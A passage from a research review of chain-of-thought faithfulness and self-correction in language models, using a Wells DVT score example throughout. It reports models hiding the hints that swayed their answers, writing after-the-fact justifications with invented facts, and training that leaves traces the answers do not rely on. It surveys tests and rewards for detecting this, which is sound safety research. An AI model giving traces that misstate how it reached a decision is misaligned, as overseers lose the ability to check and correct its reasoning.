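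This doesn't prove that changing strategy causes errors. A model may be more likely to change strategy when its first one is failing, so the change could correct a few traces and still be associated with low accuracy. To measure the effect, researchers would have to stop a trace just before the change and compare continuations with and without it.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by having the model answer each question twice, the second time with an added cue to rethink the problem. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers (50,574) and changed 22.8% of its right answers (23,500) to wrong ones. These rates are almost equal, so accuracy rose mainly because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At a starting accuracy of 60%, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by more than 4 points.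 The cue helped this weak model, but the result is a poor guide to how it would affect a strong one.

### Recovery from bad training traces

Recovery can also mean that reinforcement learning undoes the damage from training on faulty examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted mistakes into GSM8K solutions, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and carried each one through to the end of the solution. They fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data, with different kinds and amounts of corruption, then trained each copy with GRPO. All the scores below are the chance that at least one of two answers is right.

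Models fine-tuned on correct solutions scored 43.6%, while those fine-tuned on fully corrupted data averaged 13.8%. After GRPO, both reached about 60%. Fine-tuning on just eight one-line additions with false sums led to 69.3% after GRPO, compared with 35.0% for GRPO without fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning examples mainly teach the model a format, and that it learns to reason during reinforcement learning.

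These experiments don't measure self-correction. The corrupted solutions contain errors but no repairs, and the test counts only right answers, so it doesn't show whether the model made a mistake along the way. GRPO could have produced the same recovery by making bad traces less likely. The researchers leave self-correction to future work, and their results come from one small model on one set of arithmetic problems.

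### Whether expert procedures have helped

There is no good evidence yet that rewarding expert procedures improves self-correction. Models trained with SCoRe, S2R and Multi-Layer GRPO did correct some of their own mistakes in tests, but the rewards depended on whether answers and checks were right, not on whether the model followed an expert procedure.

Studies that reward expert procedures mostly report that the model checks its work more. Deng and colleagues give examples of planning and verification after training with step matching, but they do not count repairs. In Clinical-R1, Gu and colleagues used a language model to count corrections and found more per response after training, but they did not report how many turned a wrong answer into a right one. In FaithMed, Zhang and colleagues' "assess" score stayed low, and it measured whether the model reviewed its decision, not whether it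 repaired an error. Some rewards may even make repair less likely, a possibility discussed in "Rewarding the model for relying on its trace".

One likely reason is that polished expert solutions seldom contain errors. A worked example of the Wells score would list the right findings and add them up correctly, without showing a doctor misreading the calf measurement, noticing that the total looked too low and going back to the notes. The training prompts in step matching also lack such mistakes and corrections.

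*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found direct evidence of this gap in training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets it examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median counts of such words were 30 and 170. These words don't prove that the reasoning models' traces contain corrections, but their absence suggests that the ordinary examples contain very few.

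Training a model on more checking does not necessarily teach it to correct its mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct reasoning traces, cut off after the answer had been stated one to six times. The models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The extra text consisted mostly of rechecks of answers that were already right, so it gave the models little practice at correcting wrong ones.

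### Planting errors

A more direct test is to put a known error into a model's work and see whether the model repairs it. Tsui did this with 14 models not trained for long reasoning. The same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written response. The comparison gives what Tsui calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

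A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's, but 30% when it is its own, has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot was 64.5%, so the models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Models trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

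Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Inserting the word can therefore trigger a correction, even though its presence in an ordinary trace is not evidence that the model corrected anything. But every question in this benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how many correct answers adding "Wait" would turn into wrong ones.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

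A similar experiment could settle whether expert procedures improve self-correction:

1. Train copies of one model on the same questions with three different rewards: the outcome alone, the outcome plus the expert procedure, and the outcome plus an equally long but irrelevant procedure. Repeat each with several random seeds.
2. Have each copy begin traces for new cases and stop them partway. In half of them, insert an error, such as "no pitting oedema" when the notes record it. Leave the rest unchanged.
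3. Let the model continue without a hint, and record how many planted errors it repairs and how many sound traces it spoils.
4. Repeat the test with errors that the models made themselves.

The invented Wells patient has three points. Missing the oedema leaves two, which still gives "DVT likely", so a right answer would not show whether the model had noticed the error. A patient with exactly two points would be better, because losing one changes the result to "unlikely". The errors should also appear at different points in the trace. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which success at correction did not steadily rise or fall with the depth of the error.

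With 400 planted errors for each reward, a difference between fix rates of 30% and 40% would be about three standard errors. If the copy trained on the expert procedure fixed more errors than both other copies, without introducing errors into more sound traces, this would be good evidence that the training had taught it to correct itself.

Researchers would have to check the trace as well as the answer. If the model leaves the error "no pitting oedema" uncorrected but still concludes that DVT is likely, it may have reached its answer without using that step.

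## Testing whether the trace reflects the decision

It takes an experiment to find out whether a model used the steps it wrote, because the text alone can't show it. The tests below are in the order one would run them, from the easiest to the most demanding. Planting a hint requires only the ability to send the model a prompt. Cutting or editing a trace requires control over the text the model continues from. Making a model unlearn a step, or reading its answer from its internal activity, requires access to the network.

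### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). A tester asks a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as an expert's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the tester checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The admission rate is the share of switches where it does. In the paper, hints changed answers without ever appearing in the traces.

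In the Wells example, the family doctor's remark works as a hint. The trace fails the test because it never mentions the remark, even though every statement in the trace is true.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two models trained to reason at length. The admission rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of written hint, all pointing to wrong answers, changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

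DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the difference. The method of judging matters a great deal, as the two sets of rates for the same traces show:

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keyword search, then three judge models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
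| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude decided whether the reasoning depended on it. The two methods disagreed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the opinion. The referral remark in the Wells example resembles this hint more than the others.

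Which text the doctor sees also matters. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and none of its final responses.

Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose any small change to the prompt makes models change 9% of their answers, spread evenly over the three other options. Then 3% of answers would land on the hinted option by chance. Hints about a previous choice changed 11% of answers in Young's study, so chance would account for more than a quarter of those switches, and a trace that didn't mention the hint would be accurate for them. Researchers could measure this background rate by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

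### Incomplete and misleading traces

A trace that omits a hint may still be accurate about the rest. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so any readable account has to leave some of it out.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of switches. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60%. So some traces that omitted the hint still affected the answer.

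Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a professor's hint and k = 16, the chance was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and below 50% for the other two models. For hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the prompt, taking more samples hardly raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

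Finding the hint mentioned in at least one of k traces is weaker support than it seems, because the chance of that rises with k even if each trace mentions the hint only occasionally. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. A doctor normally reads one trace, which may omit the hint even if another mentions it.

Their analysis of cause and effect is more persuasive. They report that a hint can act partly through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it. If the family doctor's remark led the model to dismiss a skin infection and the trace omitted the remark, the trace could still be accurate about the tally. But it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know whether the referral had biased the assessment. How much the omission matters therefore depends on what the reader needs to know.

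### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning traces short after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with and without the full trace, it didn't need the written steps. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with traces of about four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

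For the Wells patient, a tester would cut the trace after each of the ten items. The patient reaches the two-point threshold at the second positive finding, so a model following the tally might answer "likely" from there on. An answer of "likely" before the first item is more revealing, because the model has decided without writing anything down.

We still can't tell from that result how the model decided. The notes remain in the prompt, so the model may have added up the points internally or followed the remark. In the first case, the trace describes the right procedure even though the model didn't need to write it out. As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a trace written after the decision can still be faithful. To find out which explanation is correct, the tester has to vary the findings and the remark independently.

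Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, combined cutting with hints and tracked the probability of the final answer after every step. In some small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probability of the hinted answer rose during the trace, even when the trace never acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, often gave the hinted answer a high probability from the start, including when its trace acknowledged the hint. Whether a trace discloses an important cause of the answer is therefore a separate question from whether the trace influences the answer.

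A shortened trace also gives the model less information, which complicates the interpretation of any change ("Rewarding the model for relying on its trace").

### Inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model introduce a mistake into one sentence of a trace, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra problem, the second model changed 24% of a group to 20%. The original model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

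The table gives results for four of the eight tasks. Each sensitivity score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over the positions of the cut or error in the trace.

| Task | Change in accuracy from writing a trace | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 points | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
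| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The two tests rank the tasks in almost the same order. Neither measures whether the trace is useful. On LogiQA, for example, traces changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted into the trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that knows the right answer should probably give it despite a faulty trace, although the test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful. The test can therefore treat self-correction, which the previous section measured as a skill, as a fault. Reading what the model writes after the error helps to determine whether it ignored the trace. If it writes "the notes do record oedema" and restores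 the point, it is clearly using the trace.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a model can be led by an erroneous trace even if its original reasoning didn't produce its original answer. In one of Cox and colleagues' tasks, models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. In all five models, replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers, but replacing it with a misleading trace changed more than half. The misleading trace therefore changed many answers on a task where the models didn't need their own traces.

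For the Wells score, a tester could reuse the two-point patient from the previous section and insert "no pitting oedema". The test is most informative when the tester also cuts the trace, because a model that depends on its tally should respond to both changes.

How a model lays out its reasoning can affect how much it relies on that reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models that broke questions into subquestions changed their answers much more often when their reasoning was corrupted. The Wells score consists of ten subquestions, so a similar prompt would be easy to write. But the experiment used prompting, so it doesn't show that training a model on such a checklist would have the same effect.

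### Measuring importance and sufficiency

Asking only whether the answer changes misses smaller shifts in the model's confidence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the cutting test into a continuous score, the causal importance of reasoning:

importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T

T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

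JS(p, r) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(r, m), with m = (p + r)/2

KL(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

Suppose a Wells trace has four parts, and the probability of "DVT likely" after each is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.275 in natural logarithms, and between 0.9 and itself it is zero. The importance is therefore

(0.275 + 0.275 + 0.275 + 0) / 4 = 0.21

If the probability is 0.9 throughout, the importance is 0. No trace can score more than ln 2, or 0.69.

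The score depends on when the answer becomes settled as well as on how much the trace matters. If the model in this example adds four more parts that only restate its conclusion, the probability stays at 0.9 but the importance falls to 0.10, because the same decisive step now makes up a smaller share of the trace. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give an importance of only 0.07. A low score can therefore mean that the trace settled the answer early, so it helps to look at the sequence of probabilities as well as the average.

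Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, asks whether the trace contains enough information for someone else to reach the answer:

sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here q is the question and t′ is the trace with any explicit statement of the answer removed. A separate verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, answers once given both q and t′, producing ŷ(q, t′), and once given only t′, producing ŷ(t′). If the two answers match, the trace is sufficient.

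A Wells trace that lists the three findings, adds them up and compares the total with the threshold would pass, because a reader could conclude "likely" from it without seeing the notes. A trace consisting only of "I have considered the patient's symptoms carefully" would probably fail. But when there are only two possible answers, a verifier that guesses would often match by luck, so Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two.

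Sufficiency is not evidence that the model used its trace, since the Wells trace would pass even if the doctor's remark had decided the answer. A model might also depend on notes too cryptic for anyone else to follow. For people to check a decision using its trace, the trace must be sufficient and the model must have used it.

### What outcome rewards do to the trace

Yu and colleagues used these measures to study training that rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can grade, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. They chose tasks that the model could sometimes solve before training.

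Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On the matrix tasks, for example, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans without intermediate results.

The researchers then trained separate copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, these copies did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, by 5.3 percentage points on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended higher, the models trained with reasoning did better by about 18 points. Importance alone could be low for a harmless reason, such as a decisive step near the start of the trace. But the model learned the low-scoring tasks equally well without any trace, which suggests that the traces weren't necessary for those tasks.

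Importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks. Tasks with higher importance before training also tended to have higher importance afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). An outcome reward apparently preserves useful reasoning more readily than it creates it. This is consistent with GRPO, which reinforces every token of a successful response whether or not the answer depended on that token.

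The main results come from one small model on tasks chosen to suit it. They show that higher accuracy can come with less informative traces, but the figure of 19 in 40 may not hold for larger models or for medicine. Yu and colleagues also tried using both measures as rewards ("Rewarding the model for relying on its trace").

### Making the model unlearn a step

Cutting a trace removes words from the page but leaves the model's knowledge intact. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a test that changes the knowledge instead:

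1. The tester chooses questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, and divides each trace into steps.
2. For each step, the tester trains a copy of the model to make that step improbable, with a constraint that keeps its other behaviour close to the original.
3. The copy answers the question directly, without a trace.
4. If its answer differs from the original, the step counts as faithful. The trace counts as faithful if at least one step does.

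The procedure removed the targeted information while leaving the models' general abilities largely unchanged.

A trace can pass this test and still fail the cutting test, because a step may describe knowledge the model uses even if the model doesn't need to write it down. Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to traces that had omitted a hint. For every task and type of hint, at least half of the testable traces from Llama-3.2-3B contained a faithful step.

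For the Wells score, unlearning suits general rules better than facts about the patient. A tester could make the model unlearn that two points or more means "DVT likely" and see whether its answer changes. Unlearning "this patient's calf is 4 cm larger" would make little sense, because the model can still read the measurement in the notes.

Requiring only one faithful step also makes long traces more likely to pass by chance. If each of ten unlearning runs had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 40% of traces would pass that way. The test is slow as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, put the time at about 25 minutes per question for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

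### Reading the answer before the trace begins

To predict a model's final answer before it wrote a trace, Cox and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the last token of the prompt. They averaged it separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the averages:

w = mean(activity before "yes") − mean(activity before "no")

They then scored each new question by how closely the model's activity pointed in the direction w. In random pairs of one question answered "yes" and one answered "no", the score ranked the two correctly at least 99% of the time on social questions and 69–88% of the time on logical deduction, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

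An accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model has already chosen its answer. For example, a statement about history may contain an obvious anachronism that affects the early activity and also later determines the reasoning. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the network's activity as it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This usually flipped answers much more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w.

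The altered models tended to reason badly in one of two ways. Some supported the new answer with invented facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others gave true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. This second pattern suggests that the altered activity can affect the answer without acting through the stated reasons.

But the researchers kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have biased the choice of the answer token directly. Stopping the intervention just before the answer would help separate the two effects. The result also may not extend to models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In the one such model they tried, they could predict some answers but had little success changing them.

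Evidence gathered without looking inside the network also suggests that early preferences shape the trace. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were before reasoning. In their main case, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, higher initial confidence went with shorter traces that gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often supported the original answer. The model was no more accurate with a trace (69.0%) than without one (71.1%). The confidence results are correlations, but they fit the idea that a model often produces reasoning to support an answer it already favours.

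A tester could look for a direction like w in a model that applies the Wells score. The test cases should include patients whose findings and referral remarks disagree, because otherwise activity along that direction before the ten-item tally might reflect a swollen, tender leg rather than the remark. If the early activity matches the remark and predicts the answer even when the findings contradict the remark, the tally is probably a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

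### Matching concepts is not the same as using them

Many of the rewards described earlier, such as MedCEG's node coverage, check whether a trace contains the right content. These rewards would be more reassuring if reasoning that involves the right concepts also tended to depend on them.

Wang and colleagues studied a related question inside five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, few of them active at once. Each feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They recorded the features active when a model answered a question directly, and again when it answered after writing a trace. They then removed the features common to both from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

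Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. When Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median for both measures, 54% of the cases with high overlap also had a large causal effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

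This matters for rewards for expert-like content because those rewards also measure a match. Training may teach a model to mention the three findings, and may make the corresponding concepts active inside it, while the answer still depends mostly on the remark. Applying the study to rewards is an inference, since Wang and colleagues compared two sets of internal features, not a trace's words with an expert's concepts. But words are less direct evidence of the computation than active features are, so there is little reason to expect a match in wording to be a better guide to what the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues also found influential concepts that the traces never mentioned.

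Bolla and colleagues ran an experiment closer to medical practice, deleting the clinical concepts that models had cited. To reward concepts according to their effect on the answer, a developer would need an intervention of this kind, such as removing the oedema from the notes and checking that the answer changes.

### The role of task difficulty

Tests on easy questions may exaggerate the problem. A model that can answer in one pass doesn't need a trace, but on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results to succeed. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If it is right, traces should be most informative on the difficult tasks where oversight matters most.

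Several of the results above support the idea that a model's answer depends more on its trace when the problem is harder or when reasoning helps more. Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its traces most for algebra and least for easy science questions. They also found that models relied less on their reasoning for easier versions of an addition task. Cox and colleagues had the most trouble predicting answers in advance on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found larger changes in models' confidence on graduate-level science questions than on most of the easier ones.

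But a model may need its trace to reach an answer even if the trace doesn't describe its reasoning accurately. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen and colleagues found that traces were more often unfaithful on very easy and very hard problems. On LogiQA, their specialists judged 18% of traces unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the failures on easy problems to after-the-fact justification, and those on hard problems to skipped steps and contradictions. The specialists judged only the text, so some of the failures on hard problems may be poor reasoning that was accurately written down. Even so, a model can depend on a few intermediate results in its trace while omitting or garbling the steps that connect them.

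Difficulty also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their traces on most tasks. The Wells score requires ten yes-or-no decisions and a sum, which a strong model may well do without writing anything. Traces may therefore be least informative about the decision for checklists that are simple enough to score automatically. A better test case would require several dependent calculations, such as adjusting a drug dose for weight, kidney function and another medicine.

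### How the tests disturb the model

Every test changes the situation it is meant to examine. A hint adds a new subject to the prompt. Replacing the trace with three dots gives the model text unlike what it normally continues from, and in Lanham and colleagues' experiments long rows of dots slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks. When Cox and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity strongly enough, the models stopped producing readable answers, and even random shifts flipped up to about half the answers. Unlearning one rule may damage related ones. Comparing each change with an equally large but irrelevant one helps show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

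The tests also give different results. In a small comparison on one model and one dataset, Wang and colleagues found that their measure correlated at only about 0.10 with tests that cut or edit the trace, and 0.25 with the unlearning test. They consider this reasonable because the tests examine different things. Even if they are right, a good result on one test can't stand in for the others.

Human labels can't settle the disagreement either. Shen and colleagues tested 11 ways of detecting unfaithful traces against their specialists' labels. On algebra problems, inserting errors worked fairly well for one model, with an F1 score of 67, against 37 for random guessing. Cutting the trace had an F1 score of only 11 for another model on the same problems, where guessing scored 10. Judge models matched the labels best, but both the judges and the specialists had read the text, so their agreement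 is weak evidence about what caused the answers.

### Models trained to follow an expert procedure

None of the studies in this section tested a model that had learned to follow a human expert's procedure. The evaluations of FaithMed, MedCEG and Clinical-R1 described earlier scored the content of the traces.

The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which outcome-only training had left importance and sufficiency close to zero. The "expert" was OpenAI's o3-mini, which explained its steps as if teaching a student. The fine-tuning covered the reasoning but not the final answers. After the outcome-only reinforcement learning that followed, the results were approximately:

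| Expert traces in fine-tuning | Importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Consistent with this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs changed their initial answer during the trace in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for ordinary chat models and for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

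Training a model to imitate worked reasoning can apparently make it rely more on its trace. But Yu and colleagues varied only the number of expert traces and did not compare them with equally long traces on irrelevant topics. The benefit may therefore come from learning to write intermediate results of any kind, as in the experiments with scrambled and swapped traces. Their reinforcement learning also rewarded only answers, so the study does not show what happens when a developer rewards steps for resembling an expert's.

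A fairly simple test could use the Wells score. A developer would train one copy of a model with an outcome reward and another with the outcome reward plus the Wells rubric. Both would assess new patients who score two points and have a patch of hot, red skin, so that the answer depends on how much weight the model gives to a possible skin infection. Each patient's notes would have two versions, with and without the family doctor's remark.

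Suppose the remark raises the share of "likely" answers from 40% to 70% in the copy trained with the outcome reward, and from 40% to 68% in the one trained with the rubric. If the second copy writes complete, well-grounded tallies, the rubric has improved the text but barely reduced the remark's effect on the decision. If the second copy's share had instead risen only to 45%, the rubric would have made the decision much less dependent on the remark. The developer could then cut the traces and change individual findings to test whether the decision depended on the tally instead.

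## Rewarding the model for relying on its trace

If an experiment can measure whether a model uses its trace, a developer can use that measurement as a reward. The weakest rewards require only that the trace and the answer agree. Stronger ones require the trace to help another model reach the answer. The strongest ones measure how much the answer depends on the trace.

### Agreement between trace and answer

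Training on answers alone can make a model contradict itself. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an outcome reward on multiple-choice questions from a judicial exam. As accuracy rose, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option rose from 7% to 31%. For instance, a trace might rule out option B, but the model would then choose it.

Their remedy uses a second, 7-billion-parameter model to read the reasoning and list the options described as correct in it. The policy loses reward if this list differs from the policy's final answer or if the reasoning contains no clear verdict. The checker needs no expertise in law or medicine because it only has to recognize sentences such as "option A is correct". The table shows averages over legal and medical questions for Qwen2.5-7B.

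| Training | Right answer | Trace agrees with answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 90.5% | 35.5% |
| Outcome reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| CLARity | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

The 7.5-point improvement in "final accuracy" that the abstract reports is the gain in answers that are both right and consistent with the trace. Plain accuracy hardly changed, and on legal questions it fell from 58.5% to 56.4%. Part of the gain came from rewriting easy training questions into harder ones, which by itself raised the last column to 55.1%.

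A model can avoid contradicting itself by writing less, so Lin and colleagues begin training with a short stage that rewards the model for discussing the options one by one. When they left this stage out, the traces became much shorter and more superficial. Reasoning also got worse when they used a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which caught 40% of contradictions compared with 94% for the larger one.

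For the Wells patient, a trace that concludes "DVT likely" agrees with the answer "likely" even if the family doctor's remark determined both, so the agreement isn't evidence that the model used its tally.

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to list the given facts and a plan before reasoning, and bases part of the reward on whether they refer back to these sections by name. The reward doesn't measure whether the facts affected the answer. Even so, when a hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, these models acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases on average, compared with 70% for models trained on plain traces and an outcome reward. The list of facts probably helped by giving the models a natural place to mention the hint. But every hint in this test was correct, so the models may acknowledge misleading hints less often.

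### Usefulness to another model

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, start from the hypothesis that a trace other models can follow is more likely to be faithful. Their method, ReMUL, works as follows:

1. The model being trained answers a question, and a program keeps the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines in its trace.
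2. Three "listener" models each receive the question and one of these fragments, and continue from there to an answer. They do this for all three fragments.
3. The trained model earns a point whenever a listener reaches the same answer it did, whether or not that answer is right. The maximum is nine points.

They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning questions and compared several rewards. The figures below are averages over four other benchmarks. The last two columns come from the tests that cut the trace or insert errors, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the trace.

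| Reward | Accuracy | Hints admitted | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| ReMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding listener agreement alone improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Adding a reward for right answers removed the gain in faithfulness, and the correctness part of the combined reward stopped improving during training. ReMUL therefore trains for the two goals separately, first using reinforcement learning for listener agreement, then fine-tuning a small set of added weights with a loss that covers only the final answers, not the trace. This recovered the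 lost accuracy and kept more than half of the gain in faithfulness.

The model admitted using hints most often when it was trained with a reward for mentioning them, but its answers depended less on its trace than before training, and it did not improve on the other tests.

The listeners receive the question as well as the fragment, so they may give the same answer as the trained model for reasons unrelated to its trace. If the doctor's remark biases all four models toward "likely", the listeners will give that answer whatever the fragment contains. The sensitivity scores are better evidence that the trace matters, but they rose only slightly.

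Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measure usefulness by comparing a second model's results with and without the trace. A "planner" writes the reasoning, and a fixed "executor" from the same model family uses it to produce the answer. The reward is

r = 0.5 × c + 0.5 × q × u

Here c is 1 if the executor's answer is right and 0 otherwise, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift, u, is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts each. If the executor succeeds three times with the trace and once without it, u is 0.67. If the answer is also right and q is 0.9, the reward is 0.80. If the executor succeeds every time without the trace, u is 0 and the reward is 0.50, whatever the value of q.

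For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% in programming and from 64.7% to 69.2% in mathematics, compared with rewarding only the executor's answers. Two other models gained between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The traces were also shorter than with the simpler reward, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement. But the uplift measures how much a trace helps the executor. When the planner answers by itself, its answer may still not depend on the trace it wrote.

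### Rewarding importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues tested two ways to raise their importance and sufficiency scores, which are described in the previous section. The first, fine-tuning the model on a few worked traces before reinforcement learning, raised accuracy and both scores.

The second remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the scores to the outcome reward:

r = outcome + β × importance, or r = outcome + α × sufficiency

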